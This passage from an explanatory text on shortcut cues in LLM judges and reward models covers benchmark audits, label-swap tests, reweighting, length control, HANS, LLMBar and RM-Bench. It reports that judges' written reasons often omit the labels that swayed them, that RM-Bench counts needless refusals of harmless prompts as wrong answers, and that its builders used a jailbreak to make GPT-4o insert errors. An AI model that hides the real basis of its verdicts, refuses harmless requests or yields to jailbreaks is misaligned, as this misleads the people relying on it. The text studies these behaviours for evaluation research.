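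Testing many patterns produces false alarms. On inference data, 172 distinct patterns reached the third step, and with three labels that makes 516 tests. At the usual 5% level, about 26 of them would pass by luck even if no pattern meant anything. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the patterns that pass. It also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5. For preference data, this is the odds that a response with the pattern is the chosen one, divided by the odds for a response without it. (For patterns that go with rejection, it is the odds of rejection.)

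Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery steps on each of the six parts of RewardBench 2:

| Part | Patterns that passed | Example | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headings | Chosen | 2.83 |
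| Precise instruction following | 0 | None | – | – |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |

Some of these odds ratios can make a cue seem more reliable than it is. In Factuality, 47% of responses with section headings were the chosen ones. That is well above the baseline of about 25%, since one response in four is right, but most responses with headings were still wrong.

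These patterns are facts about the benchmark, because the researchers ran discovery here without a target model, though the paper describes the results as recovering known biases of reward models. Reward models tend to favour long responses and lists, whereas in Focus, responses with more than 300 words or more than three bullet points are more likely to be the rejected ones. An evaluator that favours long responses would therefore lose points there.

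The statistics also don't show whether a pattern is a shortcut or part of the substance of the task. In Safety, the strongest pattern is a refusal phrase in reply to a prompt about personal information, with an odds ratio of 161, and every response with this pattern was the chosen one. Refusing was probably right, so a judge that rewards these refusals may be judging well. A judge that rewarded any apology, whatever the request, would still be using a shortcut. In Ties, one of the patterns is the name of a Harry Potter house, with an odds ratio of 3.60. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to noise, but the houses may be the correct answers to a question about them. Someone who knows the task has to review the list and decide which patterns are shortcuts.

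GPT-4o proposed 95 patterns for precise instruction following and none passed, which is hard to interpret. That part of the benchmark may have no surface cues, or it may have cues that a line of code can't express. Tone and topic are hard to capture in code, and Ravuru and Srivastava list them among the things their method misses.

### Testing whether a model uses the cue

An evaluator may not use every cue in the data. Testing whether it uses a particular cue requires changing that cue and checking whether the verdict changes.

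The second half of UNMASK tests whether a text classifier uses a pattern that suggests a particular label. It starts with conflict items, where the pattern is present but the label it suggests is wrong, and checks whether the classifier gives that label unusually often. Then GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B, which isn't told the correct label, confirms that it still applies. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its probability for the suggested label drops by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

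Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two small and fairly old language models they had trained on the same inference data. Of the ten patterns found in the discovery step, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. One pattern pairs an ordinary word like "is" or "there" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by about 7 points and made almost no difference to RoBERTa's. Auditing only the data would not have revealed this difference between the models.

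The strongest association, with an odds ratio of 10, was for "always" or "every" in the premise paired with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The paper lists this pattern as one that neither model uses. This evidence is limited because the test used only 27 edited examples and had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The estimated drop was 7.4 points, larger than for some patterns that passed the test.

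Film reviews give a clearer negative result. Words like "stupid" and "superb" predict whether a review is favourable, with odds ratios averaging about 5, but removing them while preserving the overall sentiment shifted BERT's predictions by less than a point on average. A reviewer who calls a film stupid usually complains about it in other ways too, so BERT probably had plenty of other evidence.

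A human reviewer checked 100 of these edits and found that the correct label stayed the same in 94. An edit can also change more than its target, and UNMASK often removes several patterns from a sentence at once. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each measured drop as an upper limit on what a single pattern contributes.

Namjoo and colleagues found similar differences between models on TruthfulQA. They trained classifiers on its answers, using the internal representations of several language models, and then wrote 131 new questions with the cues reversed. The false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length, and the true ones were short positive statements. Their six-feature classifier got every new question wrong. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B got 27% of them right, compared with 63% on questions with unmanipulated style. One based on BGE-Multi-Gemma2 got 63% right on the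 new questions and 64% on the unmanipulated ones. The two sets of questions cover different topics, so the comparison isn't exact. But the Llama classifier relied heavily on the cues and the BGE classifier hardly did, even though both had learned from the same data.

### False labels on responses

An easier experiment with LLM judges is to swap false labels between two responses and leave the responses unchanged, as in the test with invented dates. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) did this earlier with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. It used the same two dates, 1950 and 2025, as well as labels that attributed a response to an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source.

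When the first explanation had the 2025 label and the second had the 1950 label, GPT-4o picked the first in 72 of 100 pairs. With the labels swapped, it picked the first in 42. The explanations stayed in the same order, so any preference for the first position cancels out. In the override model, the difference between the two rates is h, the probability of following the cue, which is 0.30 here.

Marioriyad and colleagues call this difference the verdict shift rate and define it as the share of verdicts that flip, but it is actually the net change. A drop from 72 to 42 means that at least 30 verdicts flipped, but as many as 86 could have, with 58 going one way and 28 the other. A shift near zero could likewise hide many flips that cancel out.

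The source labels also affected the judges' choices. On the explanations, swapping "expert" and "unknown source" moved GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. On the stories, swapping "human" and "language model" moved Gemini's by 22. The paper infers a full ranking of experts first, then humans, language models and unknown sources. Parts of that ranking are uncertain because many of the shifts on explanations are only 3 to 7 points. A net shift of 7 could come from 20 flips one way and 13 the other, which could easily be chance.

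Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its written reasons. In a larger study the following year, Marioriyad and colleagues tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some of these judges did name the labels, at least when comparing explanations:

| Judge | Label | Net shift (points) | Reasons that named the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | 30 | 0% |
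| Llama 3 70B | Date | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | Ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

Whether a judge's reasons mention a label doesn't reliably show whether the label affected its verdict. Llama's choices followed the dates as much as Gemma's did, but Llama's reasons never mentioned them, while Gemma's did almost half the time. Qwen's reasons often mentioned the author's ethnicity, which had almost no net effect on its choices. On the short stories, the judges' reasons rarely mentioned any label, even when the effect was large. Swapping "educated" and "uneducated" moved Qwen's choices by 74 points, but only 13% of its reasons mentioned the label. Gender had little effect on any judge, with shifts between −6 and 4 points.

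These shifts are probably larger than the same labels would cause on an easy benchmark. Both Reddit explanations in a pair came from people trying to answer the question, so many pairs may have had no obvious winner, and in the additive model a cue matters most in such pairs. It is also debatable how irrational the judges were to follow the labels, since an expert's answer is more likely to be right and the judges had no way of knowing that the labels were false. This is a weaker justification for following the labels when judging a short story.

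The experiments with false labels show what can sway a judge, but not which cues a benchmark rewards, because the researchers invented the labels. Data audits look for those cues in the benchmark. Labels are also unusually easy to swap, whereas testing length or formatting means rewriting the response.

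## Splitting a benchmark by cue and reweighting the parts

Once researchers know which cue a benchmark rewards, they can often correct for it without collecting new data:

1. Choose a cue and write down a rule for detecting it, such as counting the tokens in each response.
2. Sort the items into cue-consistent, neutral and conflict items. This takes a margin for ties. For example, a length difference of less than 10% might count as neutral.
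3. Report the evaluator's accuracy on each part, along with the number of items and a 95% interval.
4. Choose a target mix of the parts, state it, and average the accuracies in those proportions.

The first three steps replace one number with three, and the last turns them back into one number whose meaning the reader can check.

### Easy and hard inference items

An early and influential split came from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. This is the study in which a classifier got 67% on the SNLI inference data without seeing the premise. The researchers called a test item "easy" if that classifier got it right and "hard" if it didn't. They then trained three strong inference models of the time on the usual training data and scored them on each part. They did the same with MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text:

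| Model | SNLI: all | Easy | Hard | MultiNLI: all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Every model did more than 20 points worse on the hard items. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. But random guessing would get about a third of the hard items right, and a model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would get none, so these models had also learned something about inference. The hard items also separate the models better. DIIN leads DAM by 2.3 points on the easy part of MultiNLI and by 8.3 on the hard part.

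The classifier fails both on conflict items, where the wording of the hypothesis suggests the wrong label, and on neutral items, where the wording suggests no particular label. The hard part contains both kinds, so the difference between easy and hard accuracy isn't exactly a cue gap.

*HypoNLI* (2020) uses a narrower rule, sorting only items that contain a pattern closely tied to some label. It sets the threshold for how close that tie must be at 0.8 for SNLI and 0.7 for MultiNLI. On SNLI, the easy and hard sets together contain 2,087 of the nearly 10,000 test items. A different threshold would give different sets and probably a different gap, so anyone who reports a split should also report the rule and try a second threshold.

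According to *HypoNLI*, an ideally unbiased model should score about the same on both sets. That is true only if the sets are otherwise equally difficult. One way to check is to have people answer a sample of each. If people also score 10 points lower on the hard items, shortcuts probably don't explain 10 points of a model's gap.

### How RewardBench's weights set the conflict share

Lambert and colleagues divided RewardBench into five sections: Chat (358 items), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740), Reasoning (1,431) and Prior Sets (about 17,000, from older preference data). Of the Chat Hard items, 319 are adversarial pairs from LLMBar. As a first approximation, these pairs are conflict items for surface polish, and the Chat items are mostly cue-consistent.

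The results by subset make it possible to work out how several reward models did on the adversarial pairs alone:

| Reward model | Chat | Adversarial pairs | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 99.4% | 55.5% | 83.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 42.6% | 81.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3% | 70.2% | 69.8 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 35.5% | 66.5% | 55.0 |

FsfairX got only two Chat items wrong. It scored 65.1 on Chat Hard, but that section includes 137 items that aren't adversarial, and it got 88% of those right. It got 177 of the 319 adversarial pairs right. The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 61%, so it may have done little better than chance on those pairs.

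The last row shows why researchers shouldn't report conflict accuracy alone. The tiny Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat beat FsfairX by 11 points on the adversarial pairs, but it also scored Alpaca 7B's answer above GPT-4 Turbo's in 91 of the 100 easiest Chat pairs. Its adversarial score probably comes from following some cue in the opposite direction, such as favoring short answers, rather than from judging trick questions well. Such a cue would lower its accuracy in Chat and raise it on the adversarial pairs. Gururangan and colleagues warn of a similar problem with keeping only hard items. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word would appear mostly in items with the other two labels, which creates a new cue.

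The overall RewardBench score is an average of sections, so its weights determine how much the adversarial pairs count. The four main sections have a weight of 1 each and Prior Sets has a weight of 0.5, for a total of 4.5. For FsfairX, this gives

(99.4 + 65.1 + 87.8 + 86.4 + 0.5 × 74.9) / 4.5 = 83.6

Chat Hard therefore makes up 1/4.5 of the score, or 22%. Adversarial pairs are 70% of Chat Hard, so they make up 15.5% of the total. If the benchmark weighted every item equally, they would make up 10.7% of the four main sections and only 1.6% with Prior Sets included. The choice of weights thus changes the share of these conflict items almost tenfold. The share also varies within the leaderboard, because some judges, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, have no score for Prior Sets. For those judges, adversarial pairs make up 17.5% of the total.

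Lambert and colleagues had sensible reasons for these weights. For example, they halved the weight of Prior Sets partly because its labels are noisy. But they didn't choose the weights to produce a particular conflict share, and a reader who sees only "83.6" can't tell what that share is.

Grouping items by benchmark section is also less precise than sorting them individually by cue. The researchers who built RewardBench say they designed it so that the better response is about as long as the worse one or shorter. Yet length alone predicted the label fairly well on the easy RewardBench pairs that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested. One Chat subset of 95 pairs uses two models whose answers have nearly equal average lengths, 1,790 and 1,774 characters. Even when the averages are equal, one answer can be much longer than the other in many pairs, so researchers have to measure each pair.

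FsfairX got 94 of those 95 pairs right, but *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 41.2% on a test for length bias. That test has only 17 items, so the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 64%. The two results are compatible if length mainly affects verdicts on answers that are close in quality, as in the additive model. Few pairs in the Chat subset are that close, because each compares a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's.

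### Reweighting to another conflict share

Suppose conflict items make up a share c of a benchmark, and researchers want the score for a share of t. They give each conflict item a weight of t/c and each cue-consistent item a weight of (1 − t)/(1 − c), then take the weighted average. If there are also neutral items, the weight for each group is its target share divided by its actual share. Pollsters do much the same when their sample has too few young people. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) suggests that the cues in inference data may also come from selection bias.

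In a benchmark of 1,000 items with c = 0.05 and a target of t = 0.5, each conflict item gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each cue-consistent item gets 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53, so one conflict item counts as much as 19 cue-consistent ones. Evaluator X from the earlier example scores 98% on cue-consistent items and 40% on conflict items. Reweighting lowers its overall score from 95.1% to 69%, while Evaluator Y's stays at 88%.

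The price is precision, because half of the score now depends on 50 items. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 950 × 0.53² + 50 × 10², or about 5,260, so the effective sample size is about 190. For X, the standard error rises from 0.7 to 3.5 points.

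Adding more cue-consistent items hardly helps. With 50 conflict items and a target of 0.5, the effective sample size can't exceed 200, even if the benchmark has a million cue-consistent items. Lowering the target to t = 0.2 gives weights of 4 and 0.84 and raises the effective sample size to about 680.

The right target t depends on the purpose. At t = 0.5, an evaluator that only follows the cue gets 50%, the same as guessing, so this is a natural choice for comparing evaluators in general. A firm that already knows how it will use a judge can instead set t from a sample of its own data. If the longer code change is the worse one in 20% of sampled pairs, t = 0.2 gives a better estimate of how the judge will perform there. X and Y tie at t = 0.17, so the choice between them is close for this firm.

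Reweighting assumes that the benchmark's conflict items resemble the ones the evaluator will score in use. If the benchmark's long wrong answers contain glaring errors and the firm's contain subtle ones, the reweighted score will be too high. Reweighting is also impossible when c is zero, because there are no conflict items to reweight. This is the case for the box cue in RewardBench's maths section, where the weight would be 0.5 divided by zero.

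### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting test items changes the reported score but not the evaluator, whereas reweighting or resampling training data produces a different model. Ravuru and Srivastava resampled training data using the patterns that UNMASK had found. For each pattern, they grouped the training examples by correct label and by whether the pattern was present, then retrained their text classifiers on a sample with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy rose by up to 12.6 points on HANS, an inference test designed so that a shortcut based on shared words fails.

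A retrained evaluator still needs separate scores for conflict items and cue-consistent items. It may have improved on conflict items and got worse on cue-consistent ones, in which case its overall score would fall on a benchmark with few conflict items.

### Equal weights or the worst group

With t = 0.5, a strong result on one part can make up for a weak result on the other. *Worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any part, doesn't allow this. Suppose a third evaluator, Z, gets 80% of cue-consistent items and 58% of conflict items right. With equal weights, X and Z both score 69%, but X's worst-group accuracy is 40% and Z's is 58%.

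Worst-group accuracy is closely associated with a 2020 paper by Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced Group DRO, a training method that reduces a model's loss on its worst group. A standard test is CivilComments-WILDS, in which a model has to recognise toxic online comments. The test crosses two labels (toxic or not) with eight identities mentioned in comments to give 16 groups. A model that treats any mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity will do badly in at least one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava report a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, and their method matched an earlier one that needed people to label the identities in the training data.

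Worst-group accuracy is useful when the conflict share can't be predicted, because overall accuracy can't fall below it under any mix of the groups, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same. It also detects a model that follows a cue backwards. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, for example, does worst on Chat, at 35.5%, but scores respectably on the adversarial pairs.

Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to noise. If an evaluator is right 80% of the time in each of 16 groups, and each group has 100 test items, the measured accuracies will have a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest will be about 73% on average. The measure therefore makes this evaluator look uneven when it isn't, and the problem gets worse with more groups or fewer items per group. One fix is to find the worst group using half of the items and then report that group's accuracy on the other half.

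Equal weighting seems better for ranking evaluators on a small benchmark, and worst-group accuracy seems better for deciding whether an evaluator is safe to rely on. Reporting each group's accuracy and sample size lets readers calculate either.

### Regression control for length and style

A related method corrects the scores of the models being judged. AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 instructions, and a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with a baseline model's. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Developers found that they could raise the win rate by making answers longer.

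Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

m is the tested model and b the baseline. The first term is the difference in their general strength. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh flattens out, an answer that is already much longer gains little from more length. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ values let difficulty affect the two models differently.

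To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero, calculate the tested model's probability of winning on each instruction, and average the results. For example, suppose the difference in strength is 0.2, φ is 0.8, the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer, and the third term is zero. The regression gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.81, or a 69% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 55%.

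The correction made the scores much harder to manipulate through length. The baseline model's raw win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when the researchers told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. With length control, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 2.1 still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%, though its concise answers may have been less helpful. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an improvement that is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

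The regression also made it possible to cheat by truncating the answers on which a model does badly. The bad results would then coincide with short answers, so the regression would attribute them to length and the correction would restore the lost points. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model first.

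Chatbot Arena uses the same idea with human votes. LMSYS (2024) added four style variables to its Bradley-Terry model: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The log-odds that model A beats model B become

β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄

where each β is a model's strength, each d is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the estimated effect of that difference. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the list to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Loading time is probably the cleanest case, because a user may resent a slow response but the delay has no bearing on whether the text is right.

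These regressions don't measure the judge's accuracy, because they use its verdicts without any independent record of which response was better. A judge that chose at random would have a φ of about zero and need no length correction, but its verdicts would be worthless. A judge could also keep a strong preference for length while the leaderboard built on its verdicts looks fair.

Liu and colleagues scored reward models on conflict items for length, using RM-Bench chat pairs in which the right answer is concise and the wrong one is detailed. They separately measured how much policies' win rates on AlpacaEval rose with length control. When a reward model was more accurate on the conflict items, the corresponding policy tended to gain more from length control, which suggests that it relied less on length.

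Regression control also depends on an assumption about causes. Arena acknowledges that its *sentiment control* analysis is observational and that a positive tone may accompany better answers. If so, the correction removes some credit that the models deserved.

### Mislabelled items gather among the conflict items

A sceptic could object that many apparent conflict items are just labelling mistakes. This is a serious problem when conflict items are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are true conflict items, and annotators mark the wrong response as better on a random 5% of items. About 47.5 of the 950 cue-consistent items get the wrong label, which makes them look like conflict items. About 2.5 of the 50 true conflict items also get the wrong label, which makes them look cue-consistent. The apparent conflict set then has 95 items, and half of them are mislabelled. In general, with an error rate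 of e, the mislabelled share is

(1 − c)e / [(1 − c)e + c(1 − e)]

On this set, an evaluator that never makes a mistake would score 50%, because it would disagree with every wrong label. Y would also score 50%, with 88% on the correctly labelled half and 12% on the other, and so would random guessing. X would score 21%. X's low score still shows that it follows the cue, but the set can't distinguish a perfect evaluator from random guessing. The perfect evaluator would also appear to have a cue gap of 50 points, since it would score 99.7% on the apparently cue-consistent items.

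The remedy is to relabel the apparent conflict items, preferably with experts who see neither the original label nor the evaluator's verdict. In this example, that means relabelling 95 of the 1,000 items. Items whose labels change would move to the cue-consistent part. Even if the experts also made random errors 5% of the time, the mislabelled share would fall from a half to about 5%. At c = 0.5 the problem mostly disappears, because the mislabelled share equals the error rate.

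Real error rates can be much higher than 5%. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on older preference sets does not exceed 60% to 70% because annotators disagree with each other. If 30% of labels were wrong and c were 0.05, the formula would give a mislabelled share of 89%. Disagreement isn't the same as error, since two people can reasonably prefer different answers, but a split by cue may not be very useful for data like these.

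Label errors can also be systematic. *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that GPT-4 determined the labels for some of the Chat Hard items, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. If annotators prefer long answers, they will sometimes mark a long wrong answer as the better one. The item then looks cue-consistent when it is really a conflict item, and an evaluator with the same bias gets credit for choosing the wrong answer. Relabelling only the apparent conflict items would miss these mistakes, so it makes sense to recheck a random sample of the others too.

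### When length is a real merit

The other main objection is that length is sometimes a merit, as in a legal memo, so correcting for it can lose useful information. Two studies that removed the effect of length from reward models' scores got opposite results.

Huang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of reward against length in characters and subtracted it from each response's reward. This requires no retraining and no labels, but it assumes that, on average, true quality doesn't depend on length. Across 33 reward models, the RewardBench score rose by 3.1 points on average. A few models' scores fell, by about a point at most.

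Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of human choices between answers to questions. They tried two existing corrections, one that balances the training data and one, called Odin, that trains separate outputs for length and quality and uses only the quality one. Both lowered accuracy:

| Reward model | All pairs | "Length-sensitive" pairs | "Length-neutral" pairs |
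|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| Adaptive correction | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% |

The researchers sorted the pairs by whether the chosen or the rejected response was longer, so the two groups appear to be close to cue-consistent and conflict items.

The additive model accounts for the losses surprisingly well. Fitted to the first row, it gives m = 0.25 and b = 0.61 and predicts 60% accuracy with the length effect removed, while the two corrections gave 59% and 58%. The uncorrected model was only weakly sensitive to quality, and the longer answer seems to have been right somewhat more often than not, so relying on length raised its overall accuracy.

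The same reasoning may explain the gains on RewardBench, where Lambert and colleagues tried to avoid making the better response the longer one. Removing a cue helps on conflict items and hurts on cue-consistent ones, so the net effect depends on the conflict share. Under the additive model, removing the cue would raise evaluator X's headline accuracy only if the conflict share c were above about 0.28. A rise or fall in headline accuracy is therefore not good evidence of whether a debiasing method works.

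Bu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They argue that the value of length depends on the prompt. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a short one. Their adaptive reward model has three outputs: a quality score q, a length score l, and a weight p that depends only on the prompt. The reward for response y to prompt x is

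r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · l(x, y)

This gave the best overall accuracy, though only by a point. The researchers also trained policies with these reward models. Responses averaged 198 tokens before this training, 261 after training with the uncorrected reward model, and 228 after training with the adaptive one. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive version's responses 37% of the time and the uncorrected version's 28% of the time, with ties in the rest. Judges often favour longer responses, so it is somewhat reassuring that GPT-4o preferred the shorter ones more often. Still, most of the experiments use one data set and a fairly small base model, and the researchers say that models didn't exploit length in every combination of model and data they tried.

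This objection is much stronger against subtracting a fixed amount for length than against splitting the scores. Reporting separate accuracies doesn't require assuming that length is irrelevant, because the labels already reflect whether the extra length made an answer better. Where there are enough items, researchers can also split by type of prompt. An evaluator that favours long answers to open-ended questions may be judging well, but if it also favours them for questions with a one-line answer, it will lose points on those conflict items.

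## Building pairs that set the cue against the correct answer

Splitting and reweighting a benchmark only help if it contains enough conflict items. RewardBench's maths section has none for the box cue, and a benchmark with 50 gives a noisy estimate of conflict accuracy however researchers weight the items. Researchers can write more conflict items, for example by taking an existing pair, adding headings to the wrong answer and removing them from the right one.

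Items built this way also allow a cleaner comparison than splitting an old benchmark, where the conflict items may be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. A rewritten pair keeps the prompt and the error of the original. If an evaluator gets the original right and the rewritten pair wrong, the change in style caused the mistake, provided that the rewriting changed nothing else.

### HANS and contrast sets

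McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models used a simple shortcut, predicting that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. Ordinary data could hardly expose this, because the shortcut rarely gives the wrong answer there. Among the 392,702 training examples in MultiNLI, they found 2,158 in which it gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. A test set of 10,000 items with the same mix would have about seven items in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Also, 133 of the 261 have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could get those right with a different shortcut.

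McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote their own test, called HANS. It covers the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. For each of the three, they wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. This gives 30,000 items with a conflict share of exactly 0.5. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on MultiNLI but failed nearly all the conflict items in HANS:

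| Shortcut: assume that a sentence implies... | Example where it fails | BERT when the shortcut is right | BERT when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

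The conflict items weren't harder for people. Crowd workers got 75% right when the second sentence followed and 77% when it didn't.

Training on conflict items can replace one shortcut with another. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. But in one experiment, the added data included passive sentences only in pairs where the second sentence didn't follow from the first. BERT then got every passive pair wrong where the second sentence did follow, probably because it had learned to treat the passive as a sign of the answer "doesn't follow".

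*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more general approach, the contrast set, in which experts make small edits to an existing test item, usually so that the right answer changes. The two short sentences about Schrödinger's cat, which differ by one word, are such a pair. An evaluator can't tell them apart by length or formatting, so it has to rely on the word that differs.

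### LLMBar

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) used conflict items to test LLM judges. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 instructions with two responses each, and the better response is the one that follows the instruction. For 100 "natural" pairs, they took both responses from existing preference data, which they cleaned up by hand. The other 319 are the adversarial pairs that later became part of RewardBench.

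The largest adversarial group has 134 pairs. For each one, the researchers took an instruction and found a similar but different one in the same data set. The better response is a weak model's answer to the original instruction, and the worse response is a stronger writer's answer to the other instruction. The worse response therefore tends to be more polished, but it answers the wrong question. For the remaining pairs, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction or the misleading response, or the researchers wrote the pairs by hand.

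They then ran ChatGPT-based judges eight times on each candidate pair, discarded the pair if most of the verdicts were right, and checked the remaining pairs themselves. Two researchers who hadn't built the items agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs, so the right answers were clear enough to a careful reader.

| Evaluator | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% |
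| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 77.0% | 32.6% |
| AlpacaFarm reward model (human labels) | 70.0% | 38.0% |

ChatGPT scored low partly because the researchers had kept the pairs that fooled it. That filter can't directly explain Llama 2's result, though the two models may well share weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues also gave the four adversarial groups equal weight in the average, although the largest group is the hardest for most of the judges. Weighting every pair equally instead would lower GPT-4's score to about 71% and ChatGPT's to about 28%.

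Some of GPT-4's errors came from a vaguely defined task. When Zeng and colleagues told it to put following the instruction ahead of other qualities, its accuracy on adversarial pairs rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. With the same rules, accuracy fell to 76.6% when GPT-4 was also asked to reason in writing before deciding. They observed that the written reasoning was often more biased towards the more polished response. ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve with the rules, so clearer instructions seem to help only a judge that can already tell the responses apart.

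These are old models, and current judges are far stronger. A more lasting problem is that the natural and adversarial pairs use different instructions. One set may be harder to judge, so the 20-point difference for GPT-4 can't be attributed entirely to the cue.

### How RM-Bench crosses style with correctness

RM-Bench avoids this problem by testing every combination of styles on the same prompts. In most of the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote both the right and wrong answers, so an evaluator can't pick the right answer by recognising a stronger model's writing.

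Liu and colleagues used different methods in different domains to get a strong model, GPT-4o, to make subtle mistakes. For the 129 chat prompts, they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make it insert factual errors. Annotators checked that the right answers were correct and that the wrong ones contained the error. GPT-4o answered each of 529 maths and 228 coding prompts several times, and for each prompt the researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

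Some of the 441 safety prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the wrong answer to these is a needless refusal. The rest are harmful, so the right answer is to refuse. GPT-4o did not readily write the harmful answers, so an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote them.

The original answers are detailed and formatted in Markdown. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a plain version, then summarised that to make a concise one. The researchers sort the nine comparisons for each prompt by difficulty:

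| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

When the cue is elaborate style, Easy items are cue-consistent, Normal items are neutral and Hard items are conflict items. The overall score is the plain average of the three accuracies.

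Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in October 2024. The best overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard accuracy was lowest where errors are technical, at 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Such a model would usually score a wrong proof above a right one if the wrong one looked more thorough.

SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model that the researchers used as a reward model, had the opposite tendency. It scored 57.5% on Easy, 67.6% on Normal and 69.4% on Hard, so it apparently had a mild preference for plainer answers. On a benchmark without neutral items, Skywork's score would be 89.0 − 42.4c and SOLAR's would be 57.5 + 11.9c. The two tie when

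c = 31.5 / 54.3 ≈ 0.58

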